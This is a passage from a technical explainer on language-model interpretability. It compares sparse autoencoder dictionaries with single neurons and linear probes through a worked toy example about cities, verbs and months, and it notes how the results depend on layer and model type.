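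All the main results come from dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many recent models have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many more neurons but use only some for each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, single neurons matched 20.1% of the two-word phrases, so the advantage of a learned dictionary may be smaller there.

### How all of these results can be true

If an SAE perfectly learned the four-entry dictionary for the invented sentence about Ana's journey, its cities entry would have a weight of 2 on Rome, 3 on Oslo and 0 on every other word. The description "cities" would score 0.97 for this entry and 0.40 for neuron B. A test based on descriptions would therefore favour the SAE, as in Cunningham and colleagues' results for early layers.

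A classification test would not show any advantage for the SAE. The sum of neurons B and C already separates the cities from all the other words, so a linear probe on the three neurons makes no errors. Real probes have to learn such sums from limited data. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help with this, but on average they didn't.

Now suppose the task is only to tell cities from verbs. Neuron B is enough, since it is 2 or 3 on the cities and 0 on both verbs. It also responds to months, but that causes no errors if the test contains no months. A small circuit can therefore consist of neurons that each have several meanings. The dictionary's entry for past tense is (1, 0, 0), which is neuron A alone, so a useful dictionary can contain both single neurons and combinations of neurons.

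In real models, unlike in this example, the answer depends on the layer and on where in the layer one looks. Neurons do best in the MLP activations, and transcoder features duplicate individual neurons most often in late layers. In Cunningham and colleagues' test, single coordinates of the residual stream did no better than random directions. The realistic alternatives to an SAE in the residual stream are therefore probes for labelled concepts and methods such as ICA for unlabelled ones.
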